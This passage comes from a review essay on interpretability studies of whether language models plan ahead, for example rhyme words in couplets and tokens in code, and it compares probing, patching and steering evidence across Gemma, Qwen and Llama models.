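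In a minority of its couplets, the 14B model had features for a specific upcoming word. These tended to appear where the rhyme word needed a few words before it, such as a "say 'night'" feature that was active before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen took such features from each model and boosted them in fragments of children's stories, which give a model little reason to plan. Boosting "night" changed a sentence about a girl who saw a cat and started to follow it, so that she saw a cat "in the night" instead. Boosting "dream" produced "recurring dream" and "American dream".

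These phrases set up their last word, so they look like backward planning on a small scale, but they were rare. The researchers counted a success only if the model used the word, kept the text coherent and changed the wording to suit the word. Larger models did better, but even the 14B model met all three conditions in only about 10% of cases, and the result depended heavily on steering strength. As in the test of Claude on 25 poems, the researchers, not the model, supplied the plan.

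### Why backward planning might come late

Hanna and Ameisen think that backward planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent an upcoming word and also learn how that word should change the ones before it, which works differently for articles than for rhymes. They expect a model to learn easier ways of reducing its loss first, and to learn planning only where it has spare capacity and the task is common enough to make planning worthwhile. The model would then have separate planning abilities for different tasks rather than a single planning mechanism.

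Their second reason concerns teacher forcing, the standard way of training language models, in which a model predicts each token of an existing text from the true preceding tokens rather than its own predictions. If the model wrongly predicts "a" in the accountant sentence, it incurs a loss on that token, but the text then supplies "an", so "accountant" is no harder to predict. When a model writes its own text, it has to continue from the "a".

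Teacher forcing still allows the pre-caching that Wu and colleagues found, because pre-caching only involves computing something early. But a model gets no training benefit from choosing words that make a later word easier to predict, because the text has already fixed those words. It can learn to shape earlier words only by imitating writers who did so, as people do when they write "an" before "accountant". This would help explain why forward planning develops before backward planning in Qwen-3.

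### A graph that next-token training could not solve

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) make the stronger claim in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* that, on some tasks, teacher forcing can stop a model from learning to look ahead at all. They distinguish this from the more familiar criticism that small errors build up as a model writes. With a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has about an 87% chance of containing a mistake. A model that makes such mistakes may have learned a good plan and failed to carry it out, whereas they are concerned that the model never learns the plan.

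For a problem $p$ with correct answer tokens $r_1, r_2, \ldots$, teacher forcing adjusts the model to maximise

$$\sum_i \log P(r_i \mid p, r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1})$$

The true tokens $r_1, \ldots, r_{i-1}$ on the right cause the trouble, because they may reveal the next one. Bachmann and Nagarajan show this with a "path-star" graph, in which several separate paths of equal length lead out from a central point. The model receives the centre, a goal at the end of one path, and the connections in random order, and must write out the path from the centre to the goal. Someone can avoid having to guess which path to take from the centre by following the only path back from the goal and then reversing it, much as the delivery robot reasons back from the coffee.

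Teacher forcing makes this solution hard to learn. From the second step on, the model can look up the one connection that leads outward from the point it has just been shown. The researchers call this the "Clever Hans cheat", after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its trainer's cues. Once a model has learned the cheat, only the first step can teach it anything about the goal. The model gets that step right only if it has traced the entire path back correctly, so a nearly correct method scores no better than a useless one. If each of $l$ stages could use any of $|C|$ candidate operations, the model has to find the one working combination among $|C|^l$.

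They trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 of these graphs. The networks fitted the training examples perfectly, but on new graphs of the same shape they did no better than picking a path at random, which is right 20% of the time with five paths. To confirm the cheat, the researchers gave the networks a random first step, and they almost always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Training on the reversed path, from goal to centre, made the task easy to learn. Hiding the true earlier steps during training also worked on some of the simpler graphs, but in most cases the networks then couldn't fit even the training examples.

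The same networks could learn the reversed task, so the architecture did not cause the failure. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) likewise attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), a model trained with a modified objective solved close to 100% of path-star graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, but did not test, that the same failure occurs with ordinary language. They conjecture that a teacher-forced model writing a story would invent arbitrary conflicts and then force a resolution, whereas a novelist may need to settle on the backstory that will resolve a conflict before writing the conflict itself.

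Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, disputes the scope of this argument. The original task remained unlearnable in these experiments too, but several small changes made it learnable on small graphs with teacher forcing still in place. These included training on graphs of different sizes and asking for the path to any point along an arm, not only to its end. Both changes left the cheat available, so it can't be the whole problem. Frydenlund argues that they give the model easier versions of the problem, with a goal two steps away and then three, so that it can build up to the full one. None of the methods scaled well to larger graphs, so they show that next-token training can teach this kind of lookahead, but not that it does so efficiently.

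Ordinary text is probably closer to Frydenlund's varied graphs than to the original ones, because it mixes short dependencies with long ones. That would fit the Qwen-3 results, where models learned to look one word ahead to choose an article but hardly ever planned a whole line. Teacher forcing seems to weaken the pressure to plan without removing it.

### Would reinforcement learning strengthen planning?

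If Hanna and Ameisen's explanation is right, models trained with on-policy reinforcement learning should be under more pressure to plan. In this training, a model writes its own answers and is rewarded for the result, so a badly chosen early word can make it lose the reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) gives theoretical reasons to expect a difference, at least in path-finding, where it analyses the limits of training on worked examples. It does not address unspoken plans for words.

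The nearest evidence compares base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further to follow instructions. Across 23 open models, Maar and colleagues found that signs of planning were generally stronger in the instruction-tuned versions. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of the small model Gemma-2-2B already planned in some programming tasks, but less effectively, so the later training seemed to refine an existing ability. In *Predicting vs. Acting*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2024) found that when a model trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback answers the same prompt several times, its answers tend to share certain stretches of text. They interpret this as a sign of "implicit blueprints". That evidence comes from the models' outputs, and a habit of reusing stock phrases could also produce it.

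The Qwen-3 results are mixed. The instruction-tuned versions were far better at choosing "is", but from 1.7B upwards the base versions had higher recall of "an". Hanna and Ameisen attribute this to training, since the article sentences resemble ordinary text while instruction tuning emphasises mathematics. The base models' success with "an" shows that a model can learn this small piece of planning from next-token prediction alone. None of these comparisons isolates reinforcement learning, because instruction tuning usually includes training on worked examples as well. A proper test would measure planning in a single model immediately before and after on-policy training.

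## The case that much apparent planning is improvisation

A model that predicts each next token well can produce rhymes and working code without deciding anything in advance. Some researchers therefore treat improvisation as a serious alternative explanation for text that looks planned, without denying that models plan. Nainani and colleagues conclude only that planning is "not universal", and they label each of a model's predictions as planning or improvisation.

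### How much do models prepare for later tokens?

Doubts about planning predate the work on rhyme. In 2024, Wu and colleagues used their short-sighted models to separate pre-caching, which is preparation for later tokens, from breadcrumbs, which only happen to be useful later. They call the difference in loss between a short-sighted model and an ordinary one the myopia gap, and use it to measure how much pre-caching helps.

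In one version of the artificial task, the sum of sines mattered at only one position in a hundred, so any given sine had about a 90% chance ($0.99^{10}$) of never being needed. The ordinary model still computed the sines in advance and reached a normalised error of 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the short-sighted model.

Ordinary text gave a different result. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on short passages:

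| Version of GPT-2 | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Short-sighted | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

Access to earlier tokens lowers the loss by 2.05, and the short-sighted model achieves 1.93 of that reduction, about 94%. A model of this size can therefore get nearly all the benefit of context without preparing for later tokens. Another model could read the ordinary model's activations at earlier positions but was trained to predict only the next token. Its loss was 3.26, only slightly below the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model gives up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones.

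The results still showed some sign of preparation. The short-sighted model did slightly better at the start of a passage and then fell behind, as we would expect if it used no early computation to prepare for later tokens and then lacked that information when it reached them. In the Pythia family of open models, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters up to 2.8 billion. The Pythia figures are harder to interpret, though, because Wu and colleagues retrained existing models, which may already have learned to prepare. All the passages were only 64 tokens long, too short to reveal preparation over longer distances.

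A small myopia gap is compatible with planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it. In the accountant sentence, a representation of "accountant" helps the model predict the next token, "an". Short-sighted training would reward that representation too, so it would count as a breadcrumb. The GPT-2 results are better evidence against plans that have no immediate use, such as a rhyme that a model stores at a line break and doesn't use until the end of the next line.

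### A two-part test

Nainani and colleagues wanted a test they could apply to any token in any text. They used sparse autoencoders, which are similar to transcoders but take an MLP's output and reconstruct it from a small number of active features. Each feature $f$ adds its own direction $d_f$ to the residual stream.

Suppose a model is about to write the token $y_n$, and will later write $y_m$. A feature counts as planning for $y_m$ if it meets two criteria:

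- **Future-token encoding.** The feature points to the later token, meaning that $y_m$ is among the $K$ tokens that score highest when $d_f$ is converted directly into vocabulary scores.
- **Precursor influence.** When the researchers subtract $\alpha d_f$ from the residual stream at the feature's position, $y_n$ and at least one token between $y_n$ and $y_m$ must change, and $y_m$ must disappear.

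If a feature points to $y_m$ but affects the output only when $y_m$ is due, it counts as improvisation.

Testing every feature would take too long. They studied Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with 2 billion parameters and 26 layers, using about 16,000 features per layer. For a text of 100 tokens, that makes $26 \times 16{,}000 \times 100$, or about 42 million tests. (The paper prints 4.2 million, which is ten times too low.) They narrow the search as follows:

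1. Find the circuit for the next token. They estimate each feature's effect on $y_n$ and keep the smallest set that recovers at least 60% of the original prediction with all other features set to zero. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature and position.
2. Keep the features that point to a token the model writes later, and group those with the same layer, position and target. A group contains about 50 on average.
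3. Suppress each group at several strengths and check for the three changes. If the text turns into nonsense, the group doesn't count as planning.
4. For each group that passes, work backwards to find the earliest position at which suppression still removes $y_m$.
5. Test the remaining features again at the point where $y_m$ is the next token, to identify improvisation.

Under the paper's definition, a feature that has no effect on the next token can't qualify, so starting from the circuit for $y_n$ loses nothing. But this also means a plan counts only at tokens where it is already changing what the model writes.

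### The carrot couplet in a small model

Given the carrot couplet on which Claude appeared to plan "rabbit", the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-2B wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." Running the procedure at every token leading up to "habit" found no feature that met both criteria.

Nainani and colleagues then manually inspected the roughly 26,000 features behind "habit". One group responded to sounds such as "/et/", and another to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features that pointed to "habit" affected the output only at the last word. This pattern is very close to what Anthropic's researchers had expected to find in Claude. The wording also fits improvisation, because "crunchy" describes a carrot much better than a habit. Nainani and colleagues call improvisation their working hypothesis.

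The test could have missed a plan for a sound because it looks for features that point to a particular word. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 represents a rhyme like "-ayed" with separate features for the vowel and the final consonant, and these mostly respond to fragments of words. Such a feature probably wouldn't have "habit" among its top tokens, so it would fail the first criterion even if it influenced the whole line.

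Maar and colleagues found evidence that smaller models plan sounds more than words. They tried to steer two models between "night" and "light", which rhyme. They could change the probability of either word by at most 20% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 and 50% in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Steering from one rhyme sound to another worked much better. They suggest that planning for specific words may emerge only in larger models. If so, a test based on words would tend to classify small models as improvisers.

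### Sixty programming problems

The larger experiment used 60 short Python exercises from a standard set, all of which the instruction-tuned model had solved by writing programs that passed the accompanying tests. Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation, and gave the other 36 neither label. The model also switched between planning and improvisation within a single program, sometimes from one token to the next, and they found no rule that predicted which it would use.

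In one exercise, the model has to sort a list of school subjects and marks by the mark, which is the second item in each pair. It wrote

`sorted(marks, key=lambda x: x[1])`

where `x[1]` means the second item, because Python counts from zero. After `sorted(marks`, the model could close the bracket, which would sort the list by subject, or write a comma and then specify a different order. Features pointing to "1" were active from the word "sorted" onwards, although "1" was still eight tokens away when the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model closed the bracket, "1" never appeared, and the program failed its tests. They conclude that the model wrote the comma because it was aiming at "1".

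These three changes are weaker evidence than they might seem. Once the bracket is closed, there is no place left for "1", so the other two changes follow almost automatically. The experiment shows that some features that point to "1" also help to produce the comma. This could be because the model is planning to produce "1", or because those features promote commas for some unrelated reason. Hanna and Ameisen compared their interventions with the same changes made to randomly chosen features, but Nainani and colleagues report no such comparison.

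Another exercise suggests that the criteria can accept features that aren't plans. Given the instruction "Write a function to find the nth tetrahedral number", the model correctly used the formula $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$, which counts the balls in a triangular pyramid. Nainani and colleagues identified a feature on the word "find" as the model's plan for the "2" in this formula. But activations at "find" can't contain information about later words, including "tetrahedral", so the feature can't have been a plan for this formula, even though suppressing it made the model write a different, incorrect program. The model may have formed a plan later in the prompt.

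### Cases the test can't decide

Nainani and colleagues leave a case undecided for either of two reasons, one being that the future token is already in the prompt. In an exercise about divisible numbers, they found features pointing to "for" just before the model wrote "==". Suppressing these features removed the rest of the expression, as it would if the model had planned "for", but the word had already occurred, so the features might have reflected that earlier use.

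The other reason is that suppression can break the model's output. Suppressing features for a minus sign in one program made the model write a meaningless line followed by rows of quotation marks. In another, suppressing an opening bracket made it repeat "the". This output satisfies the second criterion because all the required tokens change or disappear, but any sufficiently damaging intervention would also satisfy it.

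Excluding these cases is reasonable, but it makes the 13-to-11 count hard to generalise. If a model depends heavily on a plan, removing the plan may make its output collapse, and the procedure would then leave a real case of planning undecided. Features with several unrelated meanings can cause the opposite error. Some met both criteria although only one of their ten top tokens was a future token and the other nine were unrelated to the task.

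### Where the base model fails

Nainani and colleagues also gave the 24 classified exercises to the base version of Gemma-2-2B. It solved all 11 on which the instruction-tuned version had improvised, but only 7 of the 13 on which that version had planned. If its six failures had fallen at random among the 24 exercises, the chance that all six would be planning cases is about 1.3%. Planning therefore seems to make a difference, although the planning exercises might simply have been harder. (The instruction-tuned version solved all 24, but only because the researchers had chosen exercises it could solve.)

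The base model often failed because it planned badly. In the tetrahedral exercise, it had features for the correct "2" but also for a minus sign, which led it to the wrong formula $1 + 2(n-1)$. When the researchers suppressed the minus-sign features, it wrote the correct formula. In an exercise about arranging digits to form the largest possible number, the instruction-tuned model planned to use "sort" and began by sorting the digits, while the base model planned to use "max" and never sorted them. When the researchers suppressed "sort" in the instruction-tuned model, it made the same mistake as the base model.

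These examples suggest that planning isn't always better than improvisation. The base model got every exercise that needed no plan right, and some of its mistakes came from following a wrong plan.

### Does the result apply to larger models?

Gemma-2-2B is a very small model by current standards, so its failure to plan a couplet is weak evidence about larger models. It is also what we would expect if planning grows with size. Ma and Rui found that, among the open models they tested, only the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 relied on rhyme information stored at the line break, while the others kept reading the rhyme word itself. Nainani and colleagues expect models to differ and intend to test larger ones.

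Model size can't explain the whole disagreement, because Maar and colleagues report signs of planning in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Part of it may come from what each group changes in the model. Maar and colleagues shift the whole activation at one position, which alters everything that distinguishes one rhyme from another. Nainani and colleagues suppress one group of features in one layer, and those features cover only MLP outputs, not what attention heads add. Their test could miss a plan that is spread over several layers or positions.

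Some plans do seem to be spread across more than one position. Maar and colleagues prevented the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 from attending to the last word of a couplet's first line, to the line break after it, or to both. The model still planned well when they blocked either one, and failed only when they blocked both. If a researcher had suppressed the rhyme at only one position, the copy at the other might have preserved the plan, and the model would have appeared to be improvising.

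Maar and colleagues also tested directly whether this model was planning or improvising. They asked it questions such as "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?" and began the answer with "Now there". An improvising model would choose "is" or "are" without representing the number, so steering could change the number only by changing the verb. On this question, steering at the question mark towards the answer 1 made the model write "is" in 93% of cases and "1" in 58%. But when the researchers supplied "is" without steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering must have affected the number in some way other than through the verb.

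This is evidence that the model represents the answer before it writes the verb, but the effect was unusually strong on that question. Across the test questions whose answer was 3, steering produced "1" only 9% of the time. The steering vector might also have carried the verb and the number separately. In that case, the model would have prepared the number in advance without using it to choose the verb.

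## Is the planned word used or merely present?

An accurate probe shows that a model's activations contain information about a later word, but not that the model uses it. Some researchers call it planning when a probe can read this information, while others also require that changing the information changes the text the model writes.

### Predicting a response from its prompt

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, take the more permissive view. They recorded activations from the prompt, before the model had written anything, and trained probes to predict six properties of the coming response:

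- its length, and the number of steps in a solution to a maths problem;
- the animal the model would introduce into a story, and the option it would pick in a multiple-choice question after first explaining its reasoning;
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct, and whether it would judge a factual claim correctly.

The experiments covered four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a base version and one tuned to follow instructions. The probes beat chance on all six properties and kept some of their accuracy on a second dataset for the same task, such as a different collection of maths problems. Within a model family, length and choice of animal were easier to predict in larger models.

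A probe can predict a model's response better than chance even when the model has no plan, but Dong and colleagues conclude from such predictions that the model plans its response. Hard maths problems usually take more steps, and models get them wrong more often, so a probe that detected only difficulty would partly predict both the number of steps and whether the answer is correct. The first sentence of a story may likewise make a squirrel more likely to appear than a parrot. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether the information the probe detects influences the response.

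They also applied the probes while the model was writing. Accuracy started high, fell in the middle of the response and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, then more local writing, then a final phase in which the accumulated text makes the outcome clearer. However, they had trained the probes on activations from the prompt, so the dip could also occur because the model stores the same information differently once it is writing.

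Hanna and Ameisen consider predictability too weak a test, so they added an intervention when they repeated the animal experiment. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. On Llama-3-8B, one of the models in the original study, their probe scored between 0.6 and 0.7 in every layer but the first. Guessing among the four animals would score about 0.25. On most of the Qwen-3 models, the probe scored below 0.5.

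They then took pairs of prompts that led to different animals and copied the activations at the last token of one prompt into the other, in every layer at once. If those activations determined the animal, the model should have switched to the other prompt's animal. It switched in fewer than 10% of cases and kept its original animal in more than 70%. The intervention worked better on Llama-3-8B than on the Qwen-3 models.

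This is good evidence that the last token alone does not settle the choice. It doesn't rule out a plan spread over several tokens, because the model could still read the rest of its original prompt. Hanna and Ameisen also have doubts because nothing in the sentences prepares for a particular animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" runs into a garage, but many other animals could be small and curious.

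### Probing and patching the same couplets

Ma and Rui used both probing and patching on couplets, so they could compare the information that probes can detect with the information the model uses. They tested 14 models: six sizes of Qwen3 up to 32 billion parameters, four of Gemma-3 up to 27 billion, and four of Llama-3 up to 70 billion.

Their probes are linear, which means that they compute only

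$$\operatorname{softmax}(W\mathbf{h} + \mathbf{b})$$

from the activation vector $\mathbf{h}$. Dong and colleagues used small neural networks as probes, which can do more of the work themselves. Ma and Rui call a representation "planning-compatible" if a probe can predict the coming rhyme word from it much better than from other positions. They don't count this as evidence that the model uses the representation.

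The control probes on ordinary text failed to predict tokens eight positions ahead. In the couplets, the rhyme word came about eight tokens after the newline on average, but probes at the newline predicted it far more accurately. The newline probes also did better than probes on the first tokens of the second line, even though those tokens are closer to the rhyme.

The newline's advantage over the next token grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy between the two rose from 11 percentage points at 1 billion parameters to 38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, the gap was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clearly positive in the largest ones. Readable information at the newline is not enough, however, to conclude that the largest model in each family plans its rhymes there.

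Patching gave a different result. Ma and Rui wrote five pairs of prompts that differed in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear", and supplied the first few words of the second line. In one successful case, they replaced the activations at "fright" with those from "fear", and the model completed "and hoped that" with "someone would appear". The table gives the share of completions that switched to the new rhyme when Ma and Rui replaced the activations in all layers at one position.

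| Model | Swap at the rhyme word | Swap at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Swaps at the newline had a substantial effect only in Gemma-3-27B. In the other 13 models, the rate never exceeded 7%. Swaps at the first tokens of the second line had no effect in any model. In control tests, replacing the activations at the rhyme word with zeros or with activations from an unrelated sentence about the weather almost never produced the new rhyme, so disruption alone can't explain the effect.

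The failed swaps don't quite prove that the other models don't use the newline. The rhyme word still carried the original sound, and a model might use both positions but rely on the rhyme word when they conflict. Gemma-3-27B has a backup of this kind, since it still planned when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to either position alone. Researchers could test whether Llama-3.1-70B has one by blocking its attention to the rhyme word and checking whether it still rhymes.

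### How the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B

Ma and Rui then patched one layer at a time. In the early layers of the 62-layer Gemma-3-27B, swapping the activations at the rhyme word changed the ending, but swapping those at the newline did not. Around layer 30 this reversed, with the effect at the rhyme word dropping sharply and the effect at the newline rising to a peak of 63% at layer 33. A swap can affect later tokens only if higher layers read the swapped activations. The failure of late swaps at the rhyme word therefore suggests that, by those layers, the model has already read the information it uses from that position.

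The 63% figure is imprecise because it comes from five pairs of prompts, whose individual rates ranged from 40% to 90%. A steering experiment with more data showed the same shift around layer 30, and steering at the newline succeeded 85% to 95% of the time over the next ten layers.

The researchers then looked for the attention heads that carry the rhyme to the newline, ranking the heads in layers 27 to 45 by how much attention they paid to the rhyme word from the newline. The top three gave it at least 95% of their attention. Replacing the output of any single head at the newline had no measurable effect, and replacing the top three together had almost none, but replacing the top five changed the rhyme in 46% of cases.

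Those five heads, all in layers 28 and 30, might also have brought in information from other tokens. The researchers therefore ran a stricter test in two stages:

1. They changed only the activations at the rhyme word and recorded what the five heads then wrote at the newline.
2. They inserted those recorded outputs at the newline in an otherwise normal run.

Replacing the outputs of five selected attention heads changed the rhyme in 57% of cases, about 90% of the 63% rate from replacing the whole vector. Randomly chosen heads had no effect when replaced, and neither did MLP outputs at the newline. The rate fell to 32% when 15 heads were replaced instead of five.

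It is unclear why this model differs from the others. Tokenisation alone doesn't explain it. Gemma's tokeniser separates the comma from the newline, while those of Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them into one token, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and don't use the newline. Size alone doesn't explain it either, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger. Maar and colleagues could also steer rhymes at the newline in Gemma 2 9B, an older and smaller model that was not among the 14.

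They also found a feature in Gemma 2 9B that is active on words that rhyme with "night". In couplets with that rhyme, it is active at the newline after the first line but not after the second, when no further rhyme is due. If the activity only reflected the sound of the word before the newline, the feature should be active at both newlines. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B shows no such activity at newlines, and steering at the newline doesn't work in that model.

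### A corrected replication in two small models

In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated Anthropic's position test on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, using publicly available cross-layer transcoders. The prompts were four-line verses that broke off near the end of the last line. He suppressed the features for the expected rhyme and activated a feature for another word, one token position at a time.

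In the main example, the third line ends in "about" and the injected word is "around". Intervening at one position raised the probability of "around" to 46%, while intervening at any other position left it near one in 20 million. Llama 3.2 1B had the same sharp peak, and the probability reached as much as 78% in the main experiment.

The first version of the paper presented this as a replication of the result in Claude. In July 2026, Jacopin added a correction saying that the intervention works at the final token of the prompt in these models, whereas in Claude it worked at the newline, many tokens before the rhyme. In later experiments, he found that intervening at the newline did nothing in either small model. He now calls the final token a "commitment site" instead of a planning site.

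The correction greatly weakens the case for planning in these models. The model predicts its next word at the final prompt token, so injecting a word there would affect an improvising model too. The effect was also usually small. In the main Gemma experiment, injection raised the word's probability to 10% or more in only 9 of 136 combinations of prompt and injected word. The result at the newline agrees with what Ma and Rui found in small models.

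Jacopin also narrowed his claim that cross-layer transcoders were necessary to redirect the rhyme in Gemma 2 2B. He had made this claim because six techniques that don't use these transcoders to find rhyme features had failed. The corrected version limits the conclusion to those six techniques. One of them was activation patching, which he applied at the final token. He may have been intervening in the wrong place, since Ma and Rui succeeded by patching at the rhyme word, even in models with 1 billion parameters.

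### Can a later layer reverse the choice?

Jacopin claims more broadly that a transformer commits to an answer early, that attention heads carry the answer forward, and that no later layer reverses it, even when it is wrong. He calls this pattern prolepsis.

To test it, he pushed Gemma 2 2B towards "around" from layer 22 onwards. He then tried to correct this by pushing the model towards "back" in layers 23 to 25, at up to twice the strength. As he strengthened the correction, the probability of "around" rose from 46% to 51%, and the probability of "back" rose from almost zero to about 0.001%.

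This is weak evidence that a model can't reverse its own choices. The push towards "around" continued in the same layers as the attempted correction, so the experiment set one artificial push against another. It also covered only one prompt and one pair of words. Jacopin accepts that the result might reflect a general property of transformers, in which later layers refine a strong prediction and rarely overturn it.

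His other evidence comes from factual recall in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Replacing the activations at the subject of a sentence with those for a different subject changed the model's answer in 22.5% of cases in the first four layers, but in none of 596 cases in the last four. He concludes that the model's decision is irrevocable by then.

A simpler explanation is that the information may have moved to a different token. In Gemma-3-27B, late swaps at the rhyme word also fail, but a swap at the newline in the same layers still changes the rhyme, because the information has moved there. The facts in Llama 3.2 1B may likewise have moved from the subject to a later token before the last four layers. To show that a choice is irreversible, a researcher would have to intervene wherever the information is at that point.

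### Following a plan or rereading a cue

In most of the models that Ma and Rui tested, the ending depends on the rhyme word in the first line, with no sign that it depends on anything stored at the newline. Maar and colleagues could likewise steer the rhyme at that word in all 23 models they tested. A model that attends to the rhyme word while it writes might be following a plan or just using that word as a cue.

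There is a good case that the model is responding to the rhyme cue in the first line rather than to a planned word. Swapping the activations at the rhyme word in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Four of the five successful examples that Ma and Rui show come from the first three layers, where the vector probably represents little more than the word itself. If the first line appears to end in "fear", a model that rhymes will favor words that rhyme with "fear" whether or not it plans ahead.

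The timing fits this explanation too. Qwen-3 retrieves the rhyme from earlier in the text only when the second line is nearly finished. In Gemma 2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but contribute significantly to the output only at certain tokens, usually late in the line. We would expect this if the model used the rhyme mainly at the point where the line has to rhyme.

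The location of the information can't settle whether the model uses it. Attention heads can read from the rhyme word as well as from the newline, so a model doesn't need to copy a plan to the newline to follow it. Hanna and Ameisen count the rhyme features at the end of Qwen-3's first line as forward planning because changing them changes a word many tokens later. Ma and Rui found that swaps at the newline had almost no effect in the same model family, so they report no planning site there. These results are compatible, and the disagreement is mostly about what to call planning.

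Gemma-3-27B raises the same problem. The information that the five heads read from the rhyme word was enough to change the ending, so they may simply copy the sound of "fright" to the newline, which would still be a cue rather than a plan. The accuracy of the probes doesn't resolve this either. There are few common rhymes for "-ight", so a probe that detected only that sound could often include the right word among its top five guesses.

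A plan for a particular word would have to specify more than the rhyme sound. A first line ending in "fright" sets that sound, but the second line could end in "night" or "light". A decisive experiment would use two first lines with the same topic and the same rhyme word that lead a model to different endings. Researchers would swap the activations at the end of the first line between the two prompts, before the model starts the second line. If the ending changed from "night" to "light" and the words before it changed to suit, those activations must already have encoded a plan for a particular word. If swaps could change only the rhyme sound, and blocking attention to the first line had an effect only just before the rhyme, the better explanation would be that the model looks back at the first line's rhyme word when it reaches the rhyme.

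Claude's carrot couplet comes closest to passing this test. Both "rabbit" and "habit" rhyme with "grab it", and suppressing "rabbit" at the newline made the model lead up to "habit" instead. In the nearest equivalent in an open model, Maar and colleagues tried to steer Gemma-3-27B between "night" and "light". Their steering at the newline shifted the probability of these words, which the rhyme sound alone can't explain because the two words rhyme with each other. But they derived the steering direction from first lines that strongly suggested one word or the other, so it may also have carried a topic. A change of topic would probably make even an improvising model end on a different word. We can't tell a plan from a cue in the Qwen3 and Llama-3 swaps, because every pair of prompts changed the rhyme sound along with the word.

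## Does the plan change the words that lead up to it?

The first line's rhyme sound might affect only the model's choice of the last word in the second line, or it might also affect the choice of the words before it. Only the latter would be backward planning, and it should make the rhyme easier to guess from the rest of the second line, even for a reader who has never seen the first. Maar and colleagues tested for this effect in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They report backward planning in all of them, including sizes of Qwen-3 in which Hanna and Ameisen found little.

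### Steering a couplet towards another rhyme

The 23 models belong to the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Twelve are instruction-tuned, and the other eleven are the base versions of all but one of those. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families (groups of rhyming words, such as "king" and "ring"). They kept 20 lines per family for testing and used the other 85 to compute steering vectors for 20 pairs of families.

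Let $x(p)$ be the residual stream at a chosen layer and token when the model reads the first line $p$. To steer from family 1 to family 2, the researchers add

$$s_{1 \to 2} = 1.5 \left( \frac{1}{85} \sum_{p \in P_2} x(p) \; - \; \frac{1}{85} \sum_{p \in P_1} x(p) \right)$$

where $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two sets of training lines. (The paper's printed formula omits the division by 85, but the text describes a difference of means.) Averaging cancels much of what is peculiar to any one line, such as its subject, and keeps what the family has in common. They added the vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. For each model and pair, they used the layer and token where steering had the largest effect.

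Each model wrote 50 second lines for every test line, giving 1,000 couplets per family, plus another 1,000 under steering for each pair. The steered models ended on the new rhyme about as often as they normally ended on the correct one. Only the weakest rhymers, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, did substantially worse. The computing cost $600 to $800, according to the project's Manifund page, so other groups could afford to repeat the study.

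This first result isn't evidence of backward planning, because the steering would also affect a model that looks back at the end of the first line only when a rhyme is due.

### Finishing the line without the first one

The regeneration test looks at the words in between:

1. The model writes the second line of a couplet, with or without steering.
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second.
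3. The model, now without steering, completes what is left.
4. They count how often the new last word belongs to the intended rhyme family.

Without the first line, the model has nothing to rhyme with. If the intended rhyme still appears more often than chance, the remaining words must make it more likely. Some endings are common in English and will appear anyway, so Maar and colleagues estimated chance from how often the other rhyme families appeared.

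The test removes each line's last word and measures how often the rest of the line leads back to the same rhyme. In all 23 models, unsteered lines did so more often than expected by chance. Steered lines led back to the new rhyme at close to the rate at which unsteered lines led back to theirs. For Gemma 3 27B, the two rates were also close within each rhyme family. Steering had therefore changed earlier words in the line as well as the last one.

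Beating chance is a modest standard, though, and a shared topic could explain some of the result. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about the night, and the second line will probably stay on that subject. It may then end in "light" or "bright" even if the model doesn't take sound into account while writing it. The steered lines are harder to explain this way, since the first line still has the old rhyme. But rhyming words can also be related in meaning, as "night" and "light" are, and the steering vector may carry some of that meaning.

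When researchers blocked Gemma 3 27B's attention to both the last word of the first line and the newline, the model failed even though it could still read the rest of the line, so the general subject was evidently not enough. The highest regeneration rates also required both tokens. This narrows the topic explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the last word has a meaning as well as a sound.

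Some of the published couplets show very little preparation. For a first line about a house of "sturdy, reddish brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote unsteered second lines that ended in "a steadfast trick", "impervious to trick" and "a testament to stick". These read like sensible sentences about a solid house until the last word, which rhymes but doesn't fit. A model writing towards "trick" could have written a line in which the word made sense. The average can be above chance even if many lines are like these.

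### A changed line is not always a prepared one

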